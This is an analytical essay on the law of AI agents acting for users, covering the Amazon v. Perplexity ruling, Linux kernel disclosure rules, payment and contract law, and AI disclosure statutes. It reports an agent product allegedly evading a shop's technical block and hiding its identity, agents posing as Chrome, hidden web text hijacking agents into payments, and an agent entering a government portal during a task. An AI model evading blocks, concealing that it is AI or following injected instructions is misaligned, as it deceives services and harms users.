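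By mid-October, key Linux kernel maintainers had decided to drop the AI tag requirement, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). Linuxiac noted at the time that the change wasn't yet final. As of November 5, the documentation no longer included the tag but still required a human signature.

The Linux kernel documentation's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content* still asks contributors to disclose which tools they used, what they asked the tools to do and which parts of the work are affected. It covers older automated tools as well as chatbots, and exempts small jobs such as correcting spelling. Maintainers can treat a disclosed contribution like any other, examine it more closely, give it a lower priority or reject it. This discretion gives contributors a reason not to disclose, much as websites that refuse declared agents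 give those agents a reason to pose as Chrome.

Some maintainers had found the label useful. In July, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, wanted to keep it as a "signal" so he could review AI-assisted patches accordingly, but he later supported removing it. Laurent Pinchart, another developer, argued that clear expectations matter even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected restrictions on particular tools and said that developers should understand what they submit.

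A signature gives maintainers someone to question, though it can't prove that the person understood the code or even read it. The guidelines let maintainers reject a set of patches without detailed review if the submitter can't explain and defend it. An invented contributor could also sign, but inventing one would achieve less than opening an extra arXiv account, because the kernel has no monthly quota to evade and a new name has no record of good work.

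This approach restricts honest heavy users less than arXiv's cap does, since an experienced developer can submit ten good patches in a week, but it makes more work for reviewers. According to the documentation for AI assistants, maintainers waste too much time on unverified reports, and a report of any non-trivial bug should include an attempt at a reproducer, a test that makes the bug appear. A working reproducer is good evidence whether a person or an AI wrote it. The kernel's developers also use AI to help review patches. Posch reports that they run several advanced models on each patch, partly to catch errors that a single model might hallucinate.

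Dropping the label also makes it harder to find out later whether AI was used. Maintainers still want the information, but in the cover letter that introduces a set of patches instead of the permanent record of each change, according to an account quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). Reviewers can use it there before accepting the code, but somebody who finds a serious bug three years later would have to search old emails to learn whether an AI wrote the faulty lines, which might help them look for the same mistake elsewhere. LPAR objects to the change for this reason. A permanent label on every AI-assisted patch would make the search easier, but the kernel's label appeared on only about one change in ten, so readers could infer very little from its absence.

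## Statutes and court rulings on who acts when software acts

The Linux kernel's developers have a person sign each patch, which settles in advance who is responsible for AI-written code. When an AI agent works in a customer's account, nobody signs for each action, so a court may have to decide afterwards whether the customer or the company behind the agent performed it. Amazon's suit against the AI company Perplexity led to the first ruling on this question from a US federal appeals court, though the ruling covers only anti-hacking law.

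### Amazon refuses, and the agent keeps shopping

In 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a web browser that works much like Chrome. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon.com from a customer's logged-in account. Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products could not use its store, and repeated this afterwards, according to Judge Milan Smith's (2026) appeals court opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc.*

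The dispute centred on Comet's User-Agent string. Perplexity chose not to use a string that showed when a customer had switched on the agent, because Amazon could have used it to block the agent. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges in its complaint that it put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it. The companies disagree about whether Perplexity knowingly altered the string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

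Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026, a district judge who had called it a close case ordered Perplexity to keep its AI agent, Comet, off Amazon while the suit continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity was entering customers' accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. Amazon had also shown more than the $5,000 in losses that the CFAA requires, including staff time spent on tools to detect and block Comet. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

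### The route the messages took

On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit threw out the order because of how Comet works. When a customer asks the Assistant to find a coat, the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, such as which button to press. The browser then sends the next request to Amazon. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court took this point from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and three other organizations.

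The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. Smith reasoned that "whoever" means a person and that the Assistant, however advanced, is a tool, so either the customer or Perplexity must have accessed Amazon's computers. The Supreme Court defined access in 2021 as entering a computer system or a part of one. Smith concluded that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions, and that the customer had entered them with the Assistant's help.

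California's law defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer. The court reached the same result by asking which person had accessed Amazon or caused the access. This is the least developed part of the opinion, because a server that instructs a browser which button to press arguably causes the input that follows, and Smith doesn't explain in any detail why that reading is wrong.

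The court also relied on the rule of lenity, which requires judges to interpret ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, and if Perplexity were breaking it, customers who used the Assistant might be guilty of helping.

### The friend with the shotgun

Amazon's main precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the same court decided in 2016. Power ran a website that gathered people's contacts from several social networks. With its users' consent, it had promotional messages sent to their friends through Facebook, and it continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held Power liable under the CFAA.

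The 2016 opinion compared Power to a man who wants to borrow jewellery from a friend's safe deposit box. The friend gives him permission and the key, but he arrives at the bank with a shotgun, and the bank bans him. He then needs the bank's permission as well as his friend's. Amazon argued that it was in the bank's position.

Smith answered that the 2016 court had assumed Power accessed Facebook's computers and had analysed only whether Power had authorization. In Amazon's case, the court ruled only on access, so it never decided whether a customer's permission is enough when the shop objects. If Perplexity had entered Amazon's computers itself, *Power Ventures* would still be a serious obstacle.

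The precedent Perplexity relied on most didn't fit its case perfectly either. In 2022, a district court declined to hold the company BrandTotal liable under the CFAA for a browser extension that passively collected data Facebook had already sent to its users. Smith noted that the Assistant appears to do more than passively collect data.

### Control of the agent, and reach of the law

Amazon's best argument is that Perplexity controls what the Assistant does. A customer may say only "find me a warm coat", and Perplexity's servers then determine which pages to open and which buttons to press, even though the instructions pass through the customer's computer. Perplexity itself has described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity's comparison of the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in a customer's address at checkout, is weaker because Safari doesn't choose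 the coat.

In its petition for a rehearing, Amazon added that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents", according to MLex (2026). MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that a software trade group supported the petition. The group argued that the ruling left companies unsure when operators are responsible for their agents' actions, and that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control.

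Perplexity's supporters were more concerned about how Amazon's theory would apply to other tools. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which filed a joint brief with the American Civil Liberties Union, said computer crime laws shouldn't penalize tools that automate people's access to their own information. It also welcomed the ruling as a win for independent journalists and researchers. If a website could make a toolmaker liable for hacking by objecting to its tool, the theory might also cover browser extensions that compare prices or record which advertisements people see.

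Amazon makes a persuasive case about who controls the agent's steps, and so do Perplexity's supporters when they argue that a criminal hacking law is the wrong remedy. These positions are compatible because a company can be responsible for a bad purchase without having broken into anything. Smith left that possibility open, stating that the ruling doesn't address whether Perplexity can avoid liability in other contexts, including tort claims (civil claims for harm).

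### Back to the terms of service

The Ninth Circuit left its ruling in place on September 10, 2026, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the district court, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin's *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (2026). The accusation could matter a great deal because the ruling covers only the record the judges had. Smith expressly left open whether, on different facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant in such a way that it enters Amazon's servers.

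The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to serve agents. In a footnote, Smith wrote that Amazon can still regulate access through the terms it sets for its users. Amazon began blocking Meta's personal agent, Muse, the same weekend it was preparing the new complaint. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a notice that an unauthorized AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can't see passwords.

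Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. The law firm Ropes & Gray cites the case of hiQ, which collected data from LinkedIn. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ on the CFAA in 2022, but a district court then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with hiQ accepting a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban.

Amazon's customers, though, are the people who have most clearly agreed to its terms. Commenting on McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring hacking claims against them. They have some protection because the court held in *Power Ventures* that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA. Amazon could close their accounts instead of suing, but it would lose their business. It might prefer to argue that Perplexity caused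 the customers to break their contracts. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists this kind of claim, called tortious interference, as an open possibility.

### If the agent runs on the provider's servers

Some agents run in a browser on the provider's computers. The customer gives instructions from a phone, and the provider's browser logs in to the shop and sends the requests. Under the Ninth Circuit's reasoning, this looks much more like entry by the provider. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* warns that agents that don't relay requests through the customer's computer carry more risk.

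The provider could still argue that it isn't the one who acts. Goldman recalls a case about Cablevision, a cable company whose customers recorded programmes on equipment at the company's premises. In 2008 the appeals court in New York held that the customers made the recordings, because they pressed the button. That was a copyright case, and pressing "record" leaves far less to the machine than asking an agent for a coat does. But the ruling shows that owning the machine doesn't always make a company the one who acts.

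A shop can receive the same refund request from the same account under either design, with the same risk that the stated reason is false. The browser's location is therefore a poor guide to harm. Relying on it may also push companies to run agents on customers' computers, where shops find them harder to recognize. WSGR Data Advisor advises providers to avoid direct connections between their own systems and the websites their tools use.

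### Contracts that no person read

Contract law has long dealt with software acting for people. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts without a person reviewing each action. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or saw the terms. If a customer's agent buys a coat from a shop's ordering system, the sale isn't void just because no human was involved on either side.

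Section 9 deals with whose contract it is. An electronic record or signature belongs to a person if it was "the act of the person", and a party can prove this in any manner, including by showing how well a security procedure works. The official comments treat software as a tool and count its actions as those of the person using it, much as Smith did. So if a thief took over the customer's session, what the thief did there was not the customer's act, even though the shop has a valid login.

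The UN's trade law commission adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries may enact. It lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing what an automated system does. Without an agreement, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The model law also has an exception that UETA lacks. The other party can't rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known that. For example, a shop would have reason to question an order for 1,000 identical winter coats from someone who normally buys one, but not an order for one coat in the wrong colour.

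Courts have also had to decide what a program's owner "knew". In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led it to accept trades with another company's program at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that the other company must have known they were a mistake. In 2020, Singapore's highest court looked at what that company's programmer knew and intended, because the program could do only what he had written. It found that he hadn't known of a mistake, and Quoine lost. This approach works for programs that follow fixed rules, but it is much harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, whose developer can't list in advance what it will do and may never have considered the kind of transaction it makes.

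Section 10 of UETA lets an individual undo a mistake made while dealing with another party's software, if the software gave no chance to correct it and the individual acts promptly. A customer who types 11 instead of 1 may qualify. The section doesn't clearly help a customer whose own agent orders 11 instead of 1, because the customer made no typing mistake.

Businesses are responsible for their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discount for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

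### A $400 purchase on a $100 instruction

Suppose a customer tells an agent to spend up to $100 on shoes, and it buys a pair for $400. US payment law gives customers strong protection against theft but little protection when an agent they authorized exceeds its instructions.

For debit cards and bank transfers, federal rules define an unauthorized transfer as one that someone else starts without the customer's actual authority and that doesn't benefit the customer. Liability can be as low as $50 if the customer reports a lost card within two business days. But under the official commentary, a customer who gives a card or login to a relative or co-worker bears the full loss if that person exceeds the permission, until the customer tells the bank that the person is no longer authorized. The rules define a "person" as a human or an organization, so the commentary doesn't mention software. The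 customer would probably still owe the $400, because either the agent is just a tool and the customer made the payment, or the provider made it with the card or login the customer supplied.

Credit card law also limits liability for unauthorized use to $50, but use counts as unauthorized only if the user lacked apparent authority, meaning authority that a merchant could reasonably infer from the cardholder's conduct. In *Martin v. American Express*, an Alabama case from 1978, a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300. The court held that the $50 limit did not apply, because the cardholder had voluntarily let someone else use the card. An AI agent with a saved card and a spending limit stated only in its prompt is in much the same position as the associate. A limit that the bank enforces, like the £20 on Loosemore's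 virtual card, protects the customer whether or not the agent had authority.

Payments by a hijacked agent are harder to classify. If hidden text on a web page makes the agent send money to a stranger, the customer can argue that the stranger started the transfer. US rules treat a transfer as unauthorized when a thief obtained the customer's login by fraud. The bank may answer that the stranger never obtained the login and that the customer's own tool sent the payment. The bank's records could look the same whether or not the agent was hijacked, so the customer would need the agent's logs to show that it was.

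Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorized only if the payer consented to it, and a record that someone used the customer's card or login isn't necessarily enough to prove consent. A customer who approves a €400 payment to a named shop for shoes has consented, even if the agent described the shoes wrongly. If the customer instead authorized the shop to take a payment without stating the exact amount, they can ask for a refund within eight weeks when the amount is more than they could reasonably have expected. That rule fits an agent shopping under advance instructions quite well, but it covers only the amount, so it doesn't apply when the agent buys the wrong shoes at the right price.

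The customer may be able to return the shoes anyway. EU consumers can withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, so an agent's mistake costs them fairly little. This right doesn't cover a concert ticket for a fixed date.

### When the user is the wrong person to hold responsible

Holding the user responsible is reasonable when the user chose the task, benefits from it and could have set a limit. It gives people a reason not to give an agent their main bank card. It also lets shops trust a valid order without investigating who or what placed it.

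Holding customers responsible for a fault is unfair when they could have done nothing about it. For example, they can't inspect a model for weaknesses to hidden text, as its provider can. It may also leave the fault unfixed. Suppose a flaw leads 100,000 customers' agents to waste $20 each. The total loss is $2 million, but hardly anyone will bring a claim for $20, and if the law holds only customers responsible, the provider has little financial reason to fix a flaw that only it can fix.

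Some victims have no contract with anyone involved. If an agent floods a small website with requests, the owner may be unable to identify the user, who may have no money and may not know what happened. In other cases there is no customer, as when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian Medicare portal during the company's own research task. The law firm ZwillGen concludes from the Perplexity ruling that a developer isn't automatically responsible for its agent's activity under the CFAA, and that the wider question of responsibility remains open. A sensible division would make users responsible for the instructions and limits they chose, and providers responsible for faults that only they could find or fix. Applying it would require a record that separates the two, such as the signed mandates described earlier.

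### Limits and flags in securities trading

In 2010, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5 for brokers with direct access to an exchange. The broker's controls must block an order before it reaches the market if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, if its price or size looks like an error, or if it appears to be a duplicate. The rule applies whether a trader typed the order or an algorithm produced it. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control over these checks, so a customer can't switch them off.

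The US brokerage Knight Capital lacked such limits in August 2012, when it installed new trading software but left old code on one of its eight servers. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, its system sent millions of orders in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The rule was already in force, but the SEC found that Knight lacked adequate controls and fined it $12 million. A cap on the firm's total exposure would have limited the loss without identifying who or what sent the orders.

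Under the EU's MiFID II rules, in force since 2018, trading venues must be able to reject orders beyond preset price and volume thresholds, whether a person or an algorithm sent them. Venue members must also flag orders generated by an algorithm, and identify the algorithm and the people responsible for the order. Regulators can request this information and use it to trace a disorderly market to a particular program.

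Besides serving as a record, the label can affect a firm's duties and fees. Firms that trade by algorithm have extra duties, such as testing their systems and notifying regulators. A trading venue may also charge more to firms that use high-frequency techniques, to reflect the load they place on its systems. This charge is easier to defend than a ban because it relates to a specific cost, although a per-message fee would reflect that cost more directly.

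These rules also depend on conditions that most websites lack. Brokers hold licences, exchanges know their members, and a firm that leaves off the flag risks a fine, whereas someone running an undeclared shopping agent risks much less.

### Third parties at the bank

European banking had a dispute similar to the Perplexity one. Budgeting apps and payment companies used to ask customers for their online banking passwords, then log in as the customer and read the screen. The bank saw an ordinary session, just as a shop does when an agent uses a customer's browser.

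Under PSD2, companies can still start payments and read account data for customers, but they can no longer hide their identity from the bank. They must identify themselves every time they start a payment, or in each session if they only read account data. Rules that took effect in September 2019 require digital certificates for this, so a company can't simply type in another company's name. The companies also need authorization or registration from a regulator, and they must carry insurance or a similar guarantee.

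In return, the bank can't require a contract with the third party first. It must treat a payment order that arrives through the third party like one directly from the customer, for instance in timing and charges, unless it has objective reasons not to. It can refuse the third party access over unauthorized or fraudulent activity, but it needs evidence and must report the refusal to the regulator. If a payment was unauthorized, the bank refunds the customer first, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company's software failed. The bank can then recover the money from the third party if that company was at fault.

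| Rules | Limit that applies to everyone | Recorded label | What the label can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Credit, price and size checks on every order | None under this rule | Nothing |
| MiFID II | Price and volume thresholds at the venue | Algorithm and responsible person | Extra duties, and sometimes fees |
| PSD2 | The customer's consent to the payment | Third party's certified identity | Refusal or different treatment only for objective reasons |

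In the two European regimes, the limit is the main safeguard against harm, and the label helps people trace an action and divide the loss. PSD2 also addresses Perplexity's reason for not naming its agent, which was that doing so would have let Amazon block it. Under PSD2, a payment company that names itself to a bank gains a right to equal treatment.

If shops had to follow similar rules, Perplexity would have to declare the Assistant, and Amazon couldn't refuse it just for being an agent. Amazon might well have another reason, such as evidence that a particular agent leaks customers' data. It also has a commercial interest in whether it can refuse other companies' agents, since it offers its own shopping agents.

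The comparison is limited because a bank account holds the customer's own money, while a shop is usually free to decide how it sells. That freedom gives Amazon a fair case for choosing which agents may browse its store or place new orders. Its case would be weaker against an agent that returns a coat, because the customer has already paid for it and any right to a refund does not depend on who fills in the form.

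## Laws that require AI to be disclosed

AI disclosure laws are mostly meant to tell people when they are dealing with software. They seldom cover the information one program sends another, so an agent can obey them and still look like an ordinary browser to a shop's server. By contrast, a payment company that acts for a customer in the EU has to identify itself to the customer's bank.

### The four duties in Article 50

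Article 50 of the EU's AI Act contains four disclosure duties, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, but people who use AI for purely personal purposes don't count.

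| Duty | Who bears it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| 50(1): tell people that they are interacting with AI | Provider | The AI is obvious; authorized crime-fighting, except public systems for reporting crimes |
| 50(2): mark AI-made text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing; no substantial change to the input; authorized crime-fighting |
| 50(3): tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric data | Deployer | Authorized crime-fighting |
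| 50(4): disclose deepfakes, and AI text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Authorized crime-fighting; text with human review and editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

All four duties began to apply on August 2, 2026. An amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), had taken effect a few days earlier. According to the National Law Review, it postponed the rules for many high-risk systems to December 2027. It changed Article 50 much less, giving generative systems already on the market until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. That extension has now expired.

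### What an agent has to tell people

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires that people be informed when they are interacting with an AI system. In its guidelines, the European Commission applies this duty to agents that deal with people while booking, buying, negotiating or handling correspondence. It expects an agent to disclose both that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. The second expectation rests on the Commission's interpretation of the article. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could read the duty more narrowly.

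A provider often can't predict whom its agent will interact with. In that case, the agent should identify itself as AI wherever it is reasonably likely to reach a person, including an employee acting for a company. It has to do so by the first interaction with each person. If a shop's chatbot hands a conversation to an employee, the customer's agent has to tell the employee that it is AI. Calling the agent an "assistant" or mentioning AI in the provider's terms and conditions isn't enough. The exception for obvious AI covers only cases where there is almost no doubt.

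These rules don't cover contact between machines. The first duty doesn't apply to background calls between AI systems whose output isn't meant to reach a person, and the marking duty doesn't apply to web requests and browser actions. An employee who uses AI to draft a reply, then reviews and sends it, also doesn't have to disclose the AI under Article 50(1), because the customer is still dealing mainly with a person.

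### California's bot law and its successors

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1001* (2018), which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the person using the bot intends to deceive the other party about the content of the communication, in order to encourage a purchase or sale or to influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an online account whose actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so an account that a customer has used for years doesn't become a bot because an agent requests one refund through it.

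California considered making websites look for bots. The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2018) analysed a version that would have let users report undisclosed bots to large platforms. According to Techwire's *Senate OKs Bill Targeting Social Media Bots*, the version that passed the Senate would have required websites to investigate automated accounts. Neither provision is in the final law, which defines a large platform but uses the term only in a clause exempting platforms' service providers from any duty. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), covered in an analysis by the California Assembly, would have removed that clause and required disclosure before any interaction, but it stalled in committee in August 2025.

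Newer state laws focus on businesses that use AI to talk to customers. Under the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a supplier must disclose the AI if a customer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. In high-risk conversations, such as those that collect health data or give legal advice, members of licensed professions must disclose it without being asked. A business is safe from enforcement of these duties if its AI identifies itself as AI at the start of the conversation and throughout. The Maine Revised Statutes' *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) instead requires a notice whenever a reasonable consumer might otherwise believe they were dealing with a person.

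California has also passed a broader law, AB 1609, which requires companies to disclose whether a customer service representative is a chatbot. *Newsom Signs 'Common Sense' Bills on Chatbots, Loud Ads and Library Cards* (2026) reports that the law, signed on September 28, also requires large businesses to make a good-faith effort to connect a customer to a human within 15 minutes of a request, or schedule an appointment. The disclosure requirement takes effect in 2027, according to Focal News' *California's 2027 Law Blitz* (2026). A customer might well have an AI agent ask for the human, and the company's employee would then be talking to software.

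Another group of laws covers companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. New York's took effect in November 2025, according to Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025), and California's in January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers* finds that all twelve laws it compares require disclosure. ZwillGen reports that six states, including New York and Washington, require the notice to be repeated every three hours. Washington's law starts on January 1, 2027 and exempts systems used only for customer service, according to the National Law Review's *Washington State Passes AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026).

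In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a narrower law. From January 2027, the new law requires transparency when automated tools materially influence important decisions about consumers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). GLACIS (2026), a compliance company, says the replacement dropped the old act's stand-alone duty to disclose chatbots. The new law addresses how a business reaches its decision, which can matter more to a rejected applicant than whether a person or an AI wrote the rejection.

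### China makes platforms look

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, ask more of the services that receive AI content. The company that generates the content adds a label to the file's metadata and, where the content could confuse people, a visible label too. People who post AI content have to declare it. A platform that distributes the post then has to check it and apply one of three labels:

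- If the metadata identifies the content as AI-made, the platform labels it as AI-made.
- If the metadata doesn't, but the user declares AI, the platform labels it as possibly AI-made.
- If neither does, but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI.

The third label does require detection, which is sometimes wrong. The graded wording limits the harm from these errors, because a photographer whose real picture gets a "suspected" label can still publish it. The rules govern content that platforms distribute to the public, so they would apply more naturally to a review of the coat than to the refund request.

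| Law | Who discloses | Who receives the notice | When | Must the receiving service detect AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | The AI system's provider | Anyone interacting with it | By the first interaction | No |
| California bot law | Whoever uses the bot | The person it would mislead | No set moment | No |
| Utah, consumer sales | The business | The customer | When the customer clearly asks | No |
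| Maine | The business | Consumers who might think it is human | No set moment | No |
| Companion laws | The operator | Users | At the start, at intervals, or both | No |
| China | AI companies, users and platforms | People who see the content | When the content appears | Yes, for platforms that distribute content |

None of these rules requires a service to refuse a request because AI made it. China requires platforms to label AI content, but the other laws place no duty on the receiving service. They place it on whoever built or runs the AI, and who therefore already knows about it.

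### The coat, by form and by chat

Suppose an agent returns the coat through the shop's automated form in the EU. Software handles the request and nobody at the shop interacts with the agent, so Article 50(1) requires no notice to the shop. The agent's clicks don't need marking either, because they are browser actions. Under the guidelines, the agent should identify itself to the customer it acts for at key steps, such as when it asks for authorization or reports back.

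A comment box makes the form harder to classify. If the agent writes two paragraphs about a torn lining and an employee reads them the next day, a person has received AI-made text, and the marking duty would normally apply to it. It is less clear whether the employee has "directly" interacted with the agent. Under the guidelines, direct interaction typically happens in real time or nearly so, but email also counts. A cautious provider would have its agent put "written by an AI agent for the customer" at the top of the comment.

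The form doesn't trigger the US state disclosure laws. The customer's account isn't a bot under California's definition, and a refund isn't clearly a purchase or sale. The Utah and Maine rules protect customers from sellers' undisclosed use of AI.

If the agent instead chats with a support employee, Article 50(1) applies from the first message. The agent has to disclose that it is an AI and, on the European Commission's reading, that it is acting for this customer. It also has to answer truthfully if the employee asks whether it is human. The Commission lists complaints handling among the settings where people are more easily misled and reminders are likely to be necessary.

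The result under American law hardly changes. The employee isn't a consumer in this conversation, so Utah's and Maine's laws don't apply, and California's still applies only to an automated account used with intent to deceive. An employee in Portland, Maine, may therefore have no right to a notice that an employee in Dublin would get for the same conversation.

The notice doesn't change the facts the shop checks before paying a refund, but it may affect a discretionary decision, such as whether to accept a coat returned three days late because the customer was ill. An employee who knows that the explanation comes from software might ask for a doctor's note, though a fair policy would require one from everyone.

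### Where to record that an AI acted

If the refund service ignores the type of actor, something else has to record it, or nobody can later find out whether a human or an AI chose "arrived damaged". The record could go in the credential, the message or a log opened only for investigations.

| Place | Who sees it | Best use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential | The service, before it decides | Proving who delegated what to which agent | The service can refuse the agent for being an agent |
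| Message | The person reading it | Helping that person judge what they read | It doesn't exist when no person reads anything |
| Log | An investigator, after a problem | Finding out who or what chose each step | Someone has to keep it accurately and for long enough |

The European Commission suggests that EU Digital Identity Wallets, which let people store official proofs on their phones, could also hold attestations of an agent's identity and what it may do. An employee could then check the agent's claim to act for the customer. But if agents presented the same attestations to the shop's server, the shop could easily use them to turn away every agent.

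A service can log that an actor is an AI without disclosing it to the system that authorizes the request. In the delegation example, the shop's login server could leave the agent's name out of the refund token and log it under the token's serial number, r-9f27. The refund service would then apply its rules without any indication that an agent was involved. If the coat came back undamaged, a fraud investigator could look up the serial number and find that an agent had made the request.

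This works only if the agent uses delegation. When the agent acts through the customer's logged-in browser, the shop has nothing to store, and the agent's provider holds the only good record. An investigator would have to match that record to the refund by order number and time. Because the provider might be at fault, the customer should get a signed copy when the agent finishes, which would reveal any later changes to the provider's record.

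China's rules allow a version of this trade, in which a user can ask an AI company for content without the visible label. The company may agree if the user accepts responsibility for labelling the content, but must then keep a record of the recipient for at least six months. The public no longer sees a label from the company, but investigators can still trace the content. For a refund, six months would usually be long enough for the shop to inspect the coat and notice a run of similar claims.

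A log is enough for the automated form because no person needs warning. The chat also needs a notice in the message, because the employee has to judge the story during the conversation. Putting the label in the credential makes most sense where the service has promised, or is legally required, not to refuse agents just because they are AI.

### How people react to the label

Experiments suggest that a label changes people's view of the sender more reliably than it changes how persuasive they find the message. In 2025, Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. Some participants read that an AI had written the argument, others read that a human expert had, and the rest saw no label. The arguments shifted opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average. The labels did not significantly affect the size of the shift, although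 almost 95% of the people who saw one believed it.

Also in 2025, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann reported 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less. Trust fell further when someone else exposed them. This gives people a reason to disclose if they expect to be found out, but to keep quiet if they don't. In a 2024 study by Yidan Yin and colleagues, AI-written replies made people feel more heard than human-written ones did, but people felt less heard when they believed a reply came from an AI.

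The best-known result on sales comes from a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, in which more than 6,200 customers of a financial company received sales calls from people or from a voice bot. The undisclosed bot sold as well as skilled staff, but purchase rates fell by almost 80% when it identified itself before the conversation. Disclosing later reduced sales less, but EU law doesn't allow it. People have had years of experience with AI since then, so the size of that drop is a poor guide to the effect of disclosure in 2026.

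None of these experiments tested how a support employee decides a claim presented by a customer's agent. If the loss of trust carries over to that setting, an agent that discloses it is AI could get fewer exceptions than a person with the same facts, and an agent that hides it could do better than both. The shop can reduce that disadvantage by having employees decide exceptions from a short list of evidence, such as a photo of the damage.

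### When honesty gets an agent blocked

Chen and colleagues found that 21% of sites refused requests that used the name of OpenAI's agent. Such refusals give providers a reason to hide that their agents are AI. Suppose a small provider earns $1 from each completed task, but sites can't verify its agent and 21% of them refuse it. If the agent poses as Chrome, the provider gains about 21 cents a task. If regulators catch one hidden task in 10,000, the penalty for each one caught would have to be $2,100 to cancel the gain (0.21 ÷ 0.0001).

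In general, hiding is worthwhile when *V*(*b* − *h*) is greater than *cF*, where *V* is the value of a task, *b* and *h* are the chances that a site blocks a declared agent and a hidden one, *c* is the chance of being caught and *F* is the penalty. Better detectors raise *c*, and larger fines raise *F*. But if sites treated declared agents like other visitors, *b* − *h* would be close to zero and even a small penalty would be enough to deter hiding. Perplexity's reason for leaving out an identifying string was that Amazon would use it to block the Assistant, which fits this pattern.

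Paul Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI Generated Content* notes that Article 50 requires transparency about AI. However, the article doesn't give an agent a right of access when it discloses that it is an AI. An agent could fully disclose this to a shop's support employee, and the shop could still suspend the customer's account the next day under its terms.

Lawmakers could forbid services from refusing a declared agent solely because it is AI. The case for this is strongest when the customer is using a right they already have. EU consumers can exercise their right of withdrawal with any clear statement, and since June 2026 online sellers have also had to provide a withdrawal button. The purpose of that right doesn't depend on whether the customer or their agent presses the button. A shop that blocked the agent from using it might still have to accept an email that the agent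 drafted and the customer sent.

A general ban on refusing AI agents would be harder to justify. A bereavement forum may want only human members, and a survey company needs human answers. A small shop may lack the staff to deal with agents that reserve stock and abandon it. Even if the shop refused agents only because of the cost, a court would have to determine whether it was trying to keep out a competitor's agent. Large companies could afford to go to court over this, but small ones might admit every agent to avoid it.

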